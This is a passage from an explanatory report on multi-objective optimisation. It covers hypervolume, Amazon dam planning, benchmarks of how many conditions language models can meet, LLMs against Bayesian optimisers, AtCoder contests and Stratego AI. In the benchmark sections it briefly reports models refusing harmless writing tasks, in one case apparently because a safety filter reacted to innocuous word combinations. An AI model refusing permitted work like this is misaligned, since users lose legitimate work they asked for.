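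For the three hospital sites and a reference point of (−1, −1), A's box measures 11 by 1, B's 5 by 5 and C's 1 by 11, and together they cover an area of 37. Leaving out A would lose 6 and leaving out B would lose 16, so B looks like the most valuable member of the set. If the reference point moves to (−10, −10), leaving out A would lose 60 and leaving out B would lose 16, so A now looks more valuable than B even though the sites are the same. Pang and Ishibuchi describe the same sensitivity in standard test problems, where the best spread of plans depends on the reference point if the front has an irregular shape. A reported gain in hypervolume means little unless the reference point was fixed beforehand and suits the problem.

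### Why objectives are harder than variables

Adding objectives makes it harder to say which of two plans is better, while adding variables gives the solver more arithmetic to do. By the formula given earlier, 2 × (1/2)^m, each new objective halves the chance that one of two random plans beats the other on every objective.

The number of possible weightings grows with the number of objectives. If a planner divides the total weight into 12 equal parts and shares them among m objectives, the number of ways to do so is the number of ways to choose m − 1 things from m + 11.

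| Objectives | Chance of ranking two random plans without weights | Weightings to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 13 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 91 |
| 7 | 1/64 | 18,564 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 293,930 |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | 141,120,525 |

If each weight varies in twelve steps and a solver needs a minute for each weighting, three objectives take an hour and a half and ten take 204 days. Twelve steps is a normal setting for three objectives; DEAP's documentation page *Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* uses it in its worked example. For larger numbers of objectives, MOEA Framework's *Package org.moeaframework.algorithm* describes an alternative grid with two layers, where the user sets the spacing of each layer separately.

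Allmendinger and colleagues tested the first effect on random problems with only ten yes-or-no variables, which allow 1,024 possible plans. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of the plans were Pareto-optimal. With seven objectives, about half were, and with twenty, more than 99% were. A laptop could instantly list every plan for such a problem, but the list would give almost no help in choosing one. The effect is stronger when the objectives conflict, which is when people most want help. The documentation for Optuna, an optimisation software library, warns about this effect and suggests turning some objectives into constraints.

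Most of this difficulty disappears once someone fixes the weights. Allmendinger and colleagues find that the work needed to solve one weighted problem grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. A system that "balances" 24 objectives using weights its designers chose may therefore be doing a fairly routine calculation.

### 509 dams and six objectives

*Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion* (Flecker, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compares computed plans for dams in the Amazon basin with what people actually built. It covers 158 dams that already existed or were under construction and 351 proposed ones. Each dam is one yes-or-no decision variable, so there are 509 variables and about 10^153 possible combinations. The six objectives were to increase generating capacity and to limit damage to river flow, connections between rivers, sediment movement, fish diversity and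 the climate (reservoirs give off greenhouse gases).

The researchers used dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining solutions to its parts. Unlike NSGA-II, their algorithm guarantees that its approximate front is close to the true one. It is a solver in the sense used here, although they call it artificial intelligence.

They plotted capacity against each kind of damage, adding the dams in the order they were built since 1914, and then computed the best possible results using all 509 sites. The real dams fell furthest short on river connectivity, where coordinated planning could have produced up to four times as much hydropower for the same loss. Most of that loss is recent. Less than 10% of connectivity had been lost by 2012, but three very large dams completed between 2012 and 2016 increased the fragmentation of the river network by nearly 40%. On the other four kinds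 of damage, the real dams came much closer to the optimum.

The factor of four is weak evidence that software plans better than people. Flecker and colleagues computed the gap for one kind of damage at a time, so a plan that protects connectivity may do badly on the rest. For example, the best 80-gigawatt plan for connectivity would trap far more sediment than the best one for sediment. The human planners were also trying to solve a different problem. Several countries had chosen dams mainly for energy and economic reasons and assessed the environmental damage afterwards, one dam at a time. The gap reflects the planners' different goals and lack of coordination, and it would probably exist even if every country had used a good solver.

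The results with all six objectives fit the counting arguments well. For a target of 80 gigawatts, the algorithm found about 30 optimal plans, which do very different kinds of damage. About 60% of the proposed dams appear in every optimal plan for some environmental objectives and in none for others. High Andean dams, for example, cut off little of the river network but hold back the sediment that feeds the floodplains downstream. As the researchers added objectives, fewer dams appeared consistently in the optimal plans. The researchers built a graphical tool for exploring the front because people cannot picture six dimensions, and they left society and its decision-makers to decide how to weight the objectives.

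The study is most useful for ruling out proposed dams that come close to the worst possible choice, which a government could reject before it debates the others. Carla Gomes, one of the researchers, says in Mongabay's *AI model shows how Amazon dams can be made less environmentally damaging* (2022) that the method works as "an initial filter" and is not a substitute for field work with traditional communities.

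### How an optimal plan can be wrong

A solver's proof covers only the problem as someone wrote it down. The Korean tour is the shortest possible to the second, but the walking times come from mapping software, and a closed footbridge could make another route faster. The result also depends on how large an area the model covers. When Flecker and colleagues planned for sediment in the Tapajós river basin alone, 70 of its 144 proposed dams appeared in at least half of the optimal plans. When they planned for the whole Amazon, 142 of the same 144 did, because the Tapajós carries little sediment compared with rivers from the Andes.

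Leaving out an objective can do more damage than estimating one roughly. Many of the proposed dams in Ecuador look good on the environmental objectives, but Flecker and colleagues point out that their analysis left out earthquake risk and the long distances to the places that need the power. *Sustainable Hydropower Planning in Gabon* (2022) shows how large the effect can be. An integer programme that maximised revenue alone selected 27 projects with about five times the country's current capacity, which would cut the length of free-flowing rivers in the basin from 15,025 km to 4,227 km. The researchers later ran it with a lower electricity price and a minimum of 12,000 km of free-flowing river, and the new plan left one whole sub-basin, the Ivindo, untouched. They could add the constraint because they had measured the rivers, but an optimiser's results don't reveal damage to something that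 nobody has measured.

A solver's figures can be misleading even when it reports success. Applegate and colleagues describe a standard test problem about which power stations to run on the Irish electricity grid. A well-regarded solver with its normal settings finished in 40 seconds and reported success. Its plan appeared to cost over 13% less than the true optimum, but only because it slightly broke some of the constraints. With stricter settings, the same solver had not finished after an hour. The error could be detected only by comparing the first answer with one from a more accurate solver.

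## Count how many conditions a language model can meet at once

The solver that misjudged the Irish grid broke its constraints only slightly, but a language model that writes a plan in prose can omit a constraint entirely, without any sign that it has done so. Since 2025 several researchers have measured how often this happens as the number of conditions grows. They call the conditions instructions, rules or constraints, and most of them concern the wording or layout of a text, because a program can check those. These tasks are very different from governing, but they provide the most direct evidence on whether language models can handle dozens of things at once.

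### From 500 keywords to 5,000

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must contain every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. They ran 20 models five times at each list length and measured the share of listed words that appeared exactly, so "accountable" did not count as "accountability". With 500 words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of them. OpenAI's o3 included 63%, in reports so short that about a third of the words came from the list, and Claude Sonnet 4 included 43%.

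Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were almost perfect up to about 150 words and then got worse, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and some of the weaker models dropped early and levelled off at 7% to 15%.

In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, ran the test again. According to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, three of the older models scored about the same as before, but the newer ones did so well at 500 words that Arize had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a list of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included a little over half on a list of 2,000.

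The models also failed in new ways when the lists were very long. Gemini sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote almost none of the report. Claude often refused to answer, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of harmless words. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped and said it could not fit so many terms into a coherent report.

Arize describes the improvement as "close to 10X", because models used to start leaving out words at 200 to 300 and now start at around 2,000. The match with the older results makes this believable, although the new limit varies a lot between models. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 words also misses about 50 of them. The company warns that including keywords does not prove that a model would follow other kinds of instruction.

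### Meeting most conditions and meeting all of them

Leaving out fifty keywords would not harm a business report. But if the conditions were legal duties, a plan that broke even one would not be allowed, so the relevant measure would be the chance of meeting all of them at once.

If a model meets each condition with probability p, and its failures are independent, it meets all n conditions with probability p^n. For 30 conditions, that probability is 55% when p is 98%, and 21% when p is 95%.

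| Chance of meeting each condition | All 10 hold | All 30 hold | All 100 hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

The assumption of independence matters a lot. If the failures always happened together, a model that met each condition 95% of the time would also meet all 30 conditions 95% of the time. Real plans probably fall between these two cases. In the bus town, one bad estimate of fuel costs could break several conditions at once, while a forgotten school route would break only one.

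### Tests where every condition must hold

Vasileva (2026) measured joint success directly in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Each short writing task in the test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 1 to 12 conditions drawn from 36 types. One example is an essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, avoids the letter "e", uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". For the main results, Vasileva used software to screen out contradictory combinations, and a program checked every answer.

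| Conditions at which full success fell below half | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude 4.7 Opus |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 235B, Grok 4.1 |
| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

The model that could fit nearly 5,000 keywords into a report failed more than half the time when it had to meet seven conditions of different kinds at once. On tasks with eight conditions, the 15 models met 41% of the conditions overall, but met all eight in only 5.7% of attempts.

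Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent. When failures did occur together, it was mostly because two conditions depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. Even so, multiplying the success rates for individual conditions underestimated how often GPT-5.5 met all six conditions in a task. It met each one 86% of the time, which would give 40% for all six if failures were independent, but it met all six in at least half of the tasks. One likely reason is that some tasks were harder than others, so failures clustered in the harder ones.

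The low scores are also partly due to the set-up. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), including any reasoning before the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on feasible tasks were refusals.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested prompts with up to 160 rules. Five models wrote short essays. Five fixed rules covered the length, number of paragraphs, first word, closing sentence and exclamation marks, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the percentage of essays that broke no rules.

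| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Having more rules to follow explains only part of this decline, because Claude Sonnet 5 also became less reliable on each rule. If it had been as reliable on each rule at 40 rules as it was at 10, about 77% of its essays would have followed every rule, but only 24% did. Assuming independent failures, its success rate per rule fell from about 99.4% to 96.5%, a small drop that was enough to leave most essays with at least one broken rule.

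Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to express a model's limit as a single number. The model received a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another. GPT-4o mini made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. The measurement is precise because it rests on 642,430 replacements, but GPT-4o mini is a small, old model and the only one Kutomanov measured. The 95% is a rate per replacement, so a long text would almost always contain a mistake.

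### Why the limit can be seven or 5,000

Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since a model can include 99% of the keywords and still almost never include all of them. The kind of condition also matters. A model can handle keywords one by one, because once "revenue" is in the report, it stays there as the model adds more sentences. To write exactly 50 words, the model has to keep track of the length until the end, since every added word changes the count.

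In Vasileva's results, models produced the right paragraph structure 100% of the time when that was the only condition, but only 40% of the time on average across tasks of all sizes. Success rates fell less for including required words, from 98% to 80%, and for avoiding a banned word, from 98% to 90%. Overall, success rates fell about twice as fast for conditions on structure as for conditions on vocabulary. A public budget is more like a word limit than a required keyword, because every spending decision counts against the same total.

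How much of the text a condition covers also matters. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had 17 models draft documents under conditions that applied either to one section or to the whole text.

| Model | Average score, conditions on single sections | Average score, conditions on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
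| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The models did worse on the tasks in the last column, even though those tasks had far fewer conditions. The scores are weighted shares of the conditions met, so they are a poor guide to how often a model met every condition. A language model also did some of the marking, and its marks agreed only moderately with human marks. Goldstein and colleagues did not check whether conditions contradicted each other, which could matter more when all of them apply to the same text. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that a language model would do better at writing separate plans for ten departments than at writing one plan in which all ten compete for the same money.

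Contradictory instructions certainly affected another test. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between 1 and 20 instructions, picked at random from 22. As the number of instructions rose, the share that the models followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. One instruction allowed at most 50 words and another required at least 150. A random set of 20 has an 82% chance of containing both, which makes full marks impossible. About 12% of the pairs that could be satisfied together still failed together more often than their separate failure rates would predict. Vasileva found almost no clashes of this kind, perhaps because the two tests used different instructions.

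Similarly, models become less accurate when they have to read many items at once. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave models sets of items, such as film reviews, and asked for an overall answer about each set. Performance fell slightly with 20 to 100 items and collapsed with more. The number of items affected performance more than the length of the text did. So a model that can correctly judge any single letter about the town's bus routes may still miscount the complaints in 500 such letters.

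All these limits may already be out of date. The newest models Vasileva tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, and none of the tests includes GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The tests also lack a human baseline, and a person writing the essay without the letter "e" would surely want a second draft too. Vasileva points out that a ceiling of five or six conditions is close to estimates of human working memory, but neither those estimates nor the limit of about four related variables comes from people doing these tasks.

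### Checking and repairing

Language models can also revise their first answer. An agent can keep a written list of the conditions, write a program that counts the words, and change its plan until it passes every check. Eliav recommends splitting up the work or adding a checking step once there are about 40 rules, but has not tested whether this helps.

Vasileva did test some simpler aids, each on three models. Telling a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Models could handle at most one or two more conditions when they were asked to check and revise their own answers, or when they had five attempts and the task counted as passed if any attempt succeeded. Five attempts helped less than one might expect because the models tended to fail the same tasks again. In both cases, the models got no feedback from a program on which conditions they had broken.

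That kind of feedback could make a big difference. Suppose a model meets each of 30 conditions 95% of the time, a program finds every failure, and the model repairs nine out of ten without breaking anything else. After one round of repairs, it meets each condition 99.5% of the time, and the chance that all 30 hold rises from 21% to 86%. After a second round, it is over 98%. The weakest assumption is that repairs break nothing else. Cutting an essay to 50 words may remove a required word, and cutting a bus route to save money may leave a school without a bus.

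The checker must be reliable too. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A language model judged that 66% of the answers followed all ten, but a program found that only 21% did. A town can write a program to check a budget limit, but can hardly write one to check whether a consultation was fair. If an agent can hand the conditions to a solver, the language model only has to state each one correctly, and it can do that one at a time.

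### Conditions are not objectives

Meeting 30 conditions every time would not show that a model can balance 30 objectives. All four of the original bus plans meet the hospital constraint, so plan C would get full marks on a test that only counts conditions met, even though plan B is better on both objectives.

Reliable rule-following would help with capping, which turns every objective except one into a limit. The model or a solver would still have to find the best plan within those limits, and none of these tests measures how good an allowed plan is compared with the others.

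The closest any of them comes to a trade-off is a set of 444 tasks that Vasileva designed so that the conditions could not all be met. All 15 models tended to include a required word even if it contained a banned letter, and to obey a ban on digits even if another condition called for numbers. The instructions had not ranked the conditions, so these priorities came from the models. That hardly matters in an essay, but if a town's budget limit ruled out a half-hourly hospital bus, the town would want to hear about the conflict before a model decided whether to drop the limit or the bus.

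## Compare language models with optimisation software and expert programmers

Researchers test how good a language model's plans are, not just whether they meet the conditions, by giving it a problem with a fixed scoring rule and comparing its results with those of conventional software or skilled people. In some tests the model proposes the plans itself, and in others it writes a program that finds them. Models have done much better in the second kind of test.

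### Models that propose the plans

Suppose the bus town could find out how well a timetable works only by running it for a month. NSGA-II would be a poor choice, because evolutionary algorithms often need hundreds or thousands of trials. The usual choice is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far to predict how each untried timetable would perform and how uncertain that prediction is. The software then picks a timetable with a good prediction or a very uncertain one, adds the result to its data and repeats. A language model can do the same job by reading the list of past trials and suggesting the next one.

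Language models tend to get stuck when they search the whole range of plans at once. In *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models*, Schwanke, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) tried giving the model a small part of the range at a time. Each round of their method has five steps.

1. Software divides the range of possible plans into boxes. It finds the variable on which past trials differ most, cuts at the median, and does the same again within each half.
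2. It gives every box a score.
3. It draws five boxes at random, with better odds for boxes with higher scores.
4. The language model proposes five new plans inside each of those boxes.
5. The language model predicts the results of all 25 plans, and the software runs real trials of the four that promise the best hypervolume.

The score in step 2 is

score = s(contribution) + α × [½ s(size) + ½ s(variation)].

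Contribution is the hypervolume that would be lost without the box's plans, just as removing site B lowered the three hospital sites' hypervolume by 16. Size gives large, little-explored boxes a chance of being searched. Variation is high when some plans in the box contribute much more than others. The function s puts all three on a scale from 0 to 1. During a run, α shrinks from 1 to 0.01, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on the most productive boxes.

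Schwanke and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash and allowed 50 trials per run. Twelve of their 15 problems were artificial test functions. The other three were more realistic: designing a car for frontal crashes (five variables, three objectives), designing one for side impacts (seven variables, four objectives), and producing penicillin with a high yield, little delay and low carbon dioxide emissions (seven variables, three objectives). The new method beat the same language model working without boxes on most of the 15 problems. It also beat every evolutionary algorithm on the three realistic problems, though those algorithms are poorly suited to a 50-trial limit. Two Bayesian methods outperformed it on both kinds of problem, although the paper's abstract calls it "on par" with them.

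The language model did contribute something, because the results got worse when Schwanke and colleagues replaced its proposals with random plans from the same boxes. On the side-impact problem, its predicted ranking of designs correlated at 0.87 with the true ranking. Describing the real-world problem in the prompt usually helped too, which suggests that the model drew on what it had learned about cars and chemistry. It may also have seen these problems in training, since they come from public software libraries.

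Background knowledge probably matters even more in chemistry. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) used six sets of published experiments in which chemists had already tried every combination of three to five variables, such as the solvent, the base and the catalyst. This let the researchers look up the result of any experiment a model proposed. They compared 18 language models with six versions of Bayesian optimisation, running each 20 times on every dataset.

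Five of the datasets had a single objective, to make as much of the product as possible. On these, the best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation, most clearly where good combinations were rare. One of the five is nearly useless as a test, because random guessing usually found an almost perfect combination. The models also did well on another that was probably too recent to be in their training data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of their success.

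The sixth dataset had two objectives, a high yield of the wanted product and a low yield of an unwanted one, and Bayesian optimisation beat the language models. This could mean that language models are bad at trade-offs, but one dataset isn't enough to rule out two other explanations. Chemists have studied this reaction less than the others, so the models had less to draw on. The Bayesian software also had a rule for combining the objectives. It looked for a high yield of the wanted product, then for a low yield of the unwanted one among the best candidates, while the models were told only which yield to raise and which to lower.

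In *Benchmarking Generative AI Against Bayesian Optimization for Constrained Multi-Objective Inverse Design*, Awan, Razzaq and Shahid (2025) gave older, smaller language models extra training on industrial recipes. The task was to work back from the properties a manufacturer wants to the ingredients. Their example is a resin with eight ingredients and four properties, such as hardness and viscosity. They measured the average distance between the recipes a method found and the true Pareto front. The best Bayesian method scored a perfect 0, the best language model 1.21 and a simpler Bayesian tool 15.03.

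Awan and colleagues conclude that the language model far outperformed the simpler tool. But they also report a hypervolume of about 33,356 for that tool and less than 0.00001 for the other two methods, supposedly on the same resin data. A gap that large suggests they measured the results on different scales, in which case the distances are not comparable either. The finding that the best Bayesian method beat the language model looks more reliable, although each of those two methods found only two recipes.

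| Study | Problem | Variables | Objectives | Language model against the best Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacKnight and colleagues | Five chemical reactions | 3–5 | 1 | Equal or better |
| MacKnight and colleagues | A sixth reaction | 5 | 2 | Worse |
| Schwanke and colleagues | Frontal crash | 5 | 3 | Worse |
| Schwanke and colleagues | Penicillin | 7 | 3 | Worse |
| Schwanke and colleagues | Side impact | 7 | 4 | Worse |
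| Awan and colleagues | Resin | 8 | 4 | Worse |

None of these problems comes close to having dozens of variables or objectives. In every comparison with more than one objective, the language models lost to software that uses ordinary statistics. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but so far this work gives little support to the claim that an AI can weigh every factor in a plan without running optimisation software.

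### Models that write the software

In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave language models a programming tool and three standard business problems: controlling stock, managing a network of queues and choosing which products to offer. In one version, the models received a specific problem and returned a solution. In a harder version, they received only a general description with rough ranges for the numbers, and had to write an algorithm for problems they had not seen.

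GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best existing method on almost all the problems, in both versions. Baek gave it a single untuned prompt and a fixed amount of computing. Scores also rose sharply between models released less than eight months apart.

The harder version is better evidence of what the model can do. The model has no further part in the work after handing over its algorithm, which does all the weighing. The model came up with a good method, which is the job of an operations research specialist. In all three problems, however, someone had already specified what the algorithm should optimise.

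Ha, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design*, had a language model write programs for problems with several objectives. Each program picks one of the plans found so far and changes it to try to improve the front. The system runs every program on ten sample problems and records the hypervolume it reaches and the time it takes. It keeps the programs that no other program beats on both measures, and prompts the language model to combine or alter them. A second model groups programs that work in the same way, so that the system does not fill up with near-copies. The process repeats for 20 generations.

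The test problems were tours of 20 stops with two or three objectives, delivery routes for 50 customers with two objectives, and a choice among 50 items, also with two. Ha and colleagues report that their programs beat those from earlier systems based on language models, and were competitive with traditional evolutionary algorithms while running much faster. The problems are small, and no human programmer took part. But GPT-4o mini, the small model from Kutomanov's word-replacement test, wrote the programs, so a model with a low limit on what it can handle directly can evidently still write a useful optimiser.

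The best-known industrial example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs in a similar way. One of its tasks was to help assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still partly free, which wastes the spare processing power. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a rule AlphaEvolve wrote recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which is a lot of machines for a company of that size. The rule is a short formula that compares a job's needs with a machine's free processing power and free memory. The gain came from finding a better way to combine a few quantities, not from weighing dozens of them.

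### Problems that solvers had left open

The most impressive results come from problems that conventional solvers had failed to finish. In November 2026, Rybin gave GPT-6.2 Astra a selection of unsolved problems from public test libraries (*GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, 2026). Ten were integer programmes from the MIPLIB library for which nine years of work on solvers had failed to find the best solution or to prove that a known one was the best. A single agent worked on each problem for half an hour on average, with instructions to design its own algorithm. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) gives figures for five of the runs.

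| Problem | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | Proved a solution optimal | 11 |
| bppc6-06 (packing) | Proved a solution optimal | 20 |
| bab3 (vehicle routing, 393,800 variables) | Proved a solution optimal | 34 |
| momentum3 | Found a better solution and a tighter limit on the optimum | 150 |
| comp12-2idx | No improvement | 150 |

For the packing problem, the commercial solver Gurobi found the best known solution in 2019 after about 11 hours, and Astra later proved that no better one exists. Because these are different tasks, their times do not show that Astra is 33 times faster. Rybin also tried problems with millions of variables and reports that the agents did not struggle with the scale. According to Rybin, Anthropic had obtained similar results on MIPLIB two weeks earlier with 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2.

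These results are strong evidence that a language model with tools can go beyond existing software, but weaker evidence that it could replace that software. Rybin chose problems on which solvers had failed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a solver would win on ordinary ones. Astra could search the internet, and in a few cases the best solution was already in the literature. It also relied on conventional open-source solvers for parts of the work. Astra's own contribution was to find something special about each problem's structure and write a program that used it. Human specialists do this too, but they had mostly not succeeded on these problems.

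In one of Rybin's experiments, Astra had to set the 4.6 million parameters of a small image-recognition network to minimise its error on a set of training images. The network classified every training image correctly but only about 70% of new images, against 85% for a network trained in the usual way. Astra did well on its objective, but a worse result on that objective would probably have produced a more useful network. Satalia's first schedule for the auditors had the same fault, which a more powerful optimiser would not have fixed.

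### Contests against expert programmers

The most direct comparisons with people come from AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions. In its heuristic contests, entrants write programs for optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly, and the program with the best score wins. The contests last from four hours to two weeks and draw around 1,000 people, including professionals who work on industrial optimisation.

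The Japanese company Sakana AI worked with AtCoder to turn 40 past problems into a benchmark, ALE-Bench, on which researchers can test AI systems at any time. One example problem, in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, is to write a program that chooses a given number of deliveries from a long list and plans the shortest tour, with every pick-up before its drop-off. Sakana AI also enters its own agent, ALE-Agent, in live contests, and reports in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* that the agent came 21st out of 1,000 in May 2025.

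Two months later, an OpenAI model competed against 12 of the world's best heuristic programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The task, according to ITC.ua's *Humans are still better*, was to guide a robot across a 30 × 30 grid in as few moves as possible. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the finalists. It led for most of that time and came second. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won with a score about 9.5% higher, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Yoichi Iwata, who runs the contest, thought the model was faster at raw optimisation but less creative.

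An AI system first won in December 2025, when ALE-Agent finished ahead of 804 people in a four-hour contest. Entrants had to plan 500 steps of production in a factory where some machines make apples and others make more machines. Sakana AI says that the organisers expected programs to draft a promising investment plan and then refine it by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. ALE-Agent's program broadly did this, but it could also rebuild large parts of the plan at once, and it assigned some value to machines that were not yet running.

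ALE-Agent called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 4,773 times during the contest, about once every three seconds, at a total cost of around $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models. Nochide concluded afterwards that people still showed better judgement in building the initial plan but could not match so much trial and error. The agent's win also overstates how good it was at the time, since its results across all its contests gave it a rating equivalent to 66th place among active competitors.

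OpenAI returned to the World Tour Finals in 2026. The heuristic final had a single problem and took place over two days. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), entrants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, could not submit overnight, and received their final ranking from tests on new data, which stopped a program from winning just by fitting the examples it had already seen. Anyone who won the contest and beat the AI would receive an extra 600,000 yen.

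Nobody claimed it. Psyho said OpenAI's system "completely demolished" the human competitors, even though the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour people. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

The same week, OpenAI's system also won the algorithmic final, where problems have exact answers. It solved all five, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a little software that let it use more computing power. It had no internet access. An OpenAI researcher said the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

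The human entrants in these contests also wrote optimisers. Both sides used programs to weigh hundreds of production steps or grid squares, so the number of variables can't explain who won. ALE-Agent's advantage seems to have been that it could write, run and compare far more programs in the time available. OpenAI's win in 2026, on a problem chosen to suit people, suggests that better ideas may now also play a part.

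The human entrants worked alone and to a deadline. A team with a commercial solver and several weeks would be a stronger opponent, but no AI system has faced one in these contests. If Psyho's guess is right, a town that rewrites its bus timetable once a year could easily wait the extra days, but a controller who has to reroute buses within an hour of a bridge closing could not.

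## Read the results from games with fixed rules

Entrants in AtCoder's contests compete for the best score but cannot interfere with each other's programs. Strategists usually have to deal with people who react to their plans and hide their own. Two well-studied games include some of that difficulty. In Stratego, a board game about war, each player conceals the strength of every piece. In the beer distribution game, four firms in a supply chain each decide how much to order without knowing what the others will do. AI systems have beaten the most successful player in Stratego's history and some teams of students at the beer distribution game.

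### Hidden pieces

Each Stratego player has 40 pieces, including a flag, and sets them out in secret on one side of a 10-by-10 board. The players take turns moving one piece. Each can see where the other's pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto a square held by an enemy piece, both players reveal the pieces involved, and the higher rank usually wins. Whoever captures the other's flag wins.

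Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, put the number of possible arrangements of the pieces in Stratego above 10^33. In Texas hold'em, a form of poker, a player can hold only 1,326 different hands, and the methods that beat professional poker players require far too much computation for a game with as much hidden information as Stratego. Good moves are also hard to define, because a bluff works only if the opponent doesn't expect it. Its value therefore depends on how often the player would have bluffed in other positions that look the same to the opponent.

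Sokota and colleagues' system, Ataraxos, learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did with chess. It played 163 million games against itself, and the training software made it more likely to repeat choices that led to wins. In games with hidden information, a system trained this way can cycle through strategies without improving. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that only learns to beat its own last version will switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To prevent this, the researchers pulled the system towards random play, strongly at first and then gradually less, and made smaller changes to it as training went on.

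During a match, Ataraxos also searches before each move:

1. A belief network, which learned from the self-play games, guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. It makes many different guesses.
2. For each move under consideration, the system plays the game on from those guessed positions for 40 turns, choosing the moves for both sides.
3. It estimates its chances in the positions it reaches and averages them.
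4. It makes the moves that did well more likely, then picks one at random using the new probabilities, which keeps it hard to predict.

All this took about 1.26 seconds per move on one high-end processor.

### Fifteen wins, one loss and four draws

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. In 2025 he played 20 games over three weeks against the AI system Ataraxos. He knew it would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it again. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Soon afterwards it won 38 of 40 games against people attending the world championship.

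The training cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash, an earlier Stratego system from Google DeepMind, cost between $3 million and $4.5 million and took 5.5 billion games. DeepNash also illustrates why the choice of opponents matters. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, which the company called the world's biggest online Stratego platform. But Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that those who remained did not know they were playing a machine. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it, including Niemeijer.

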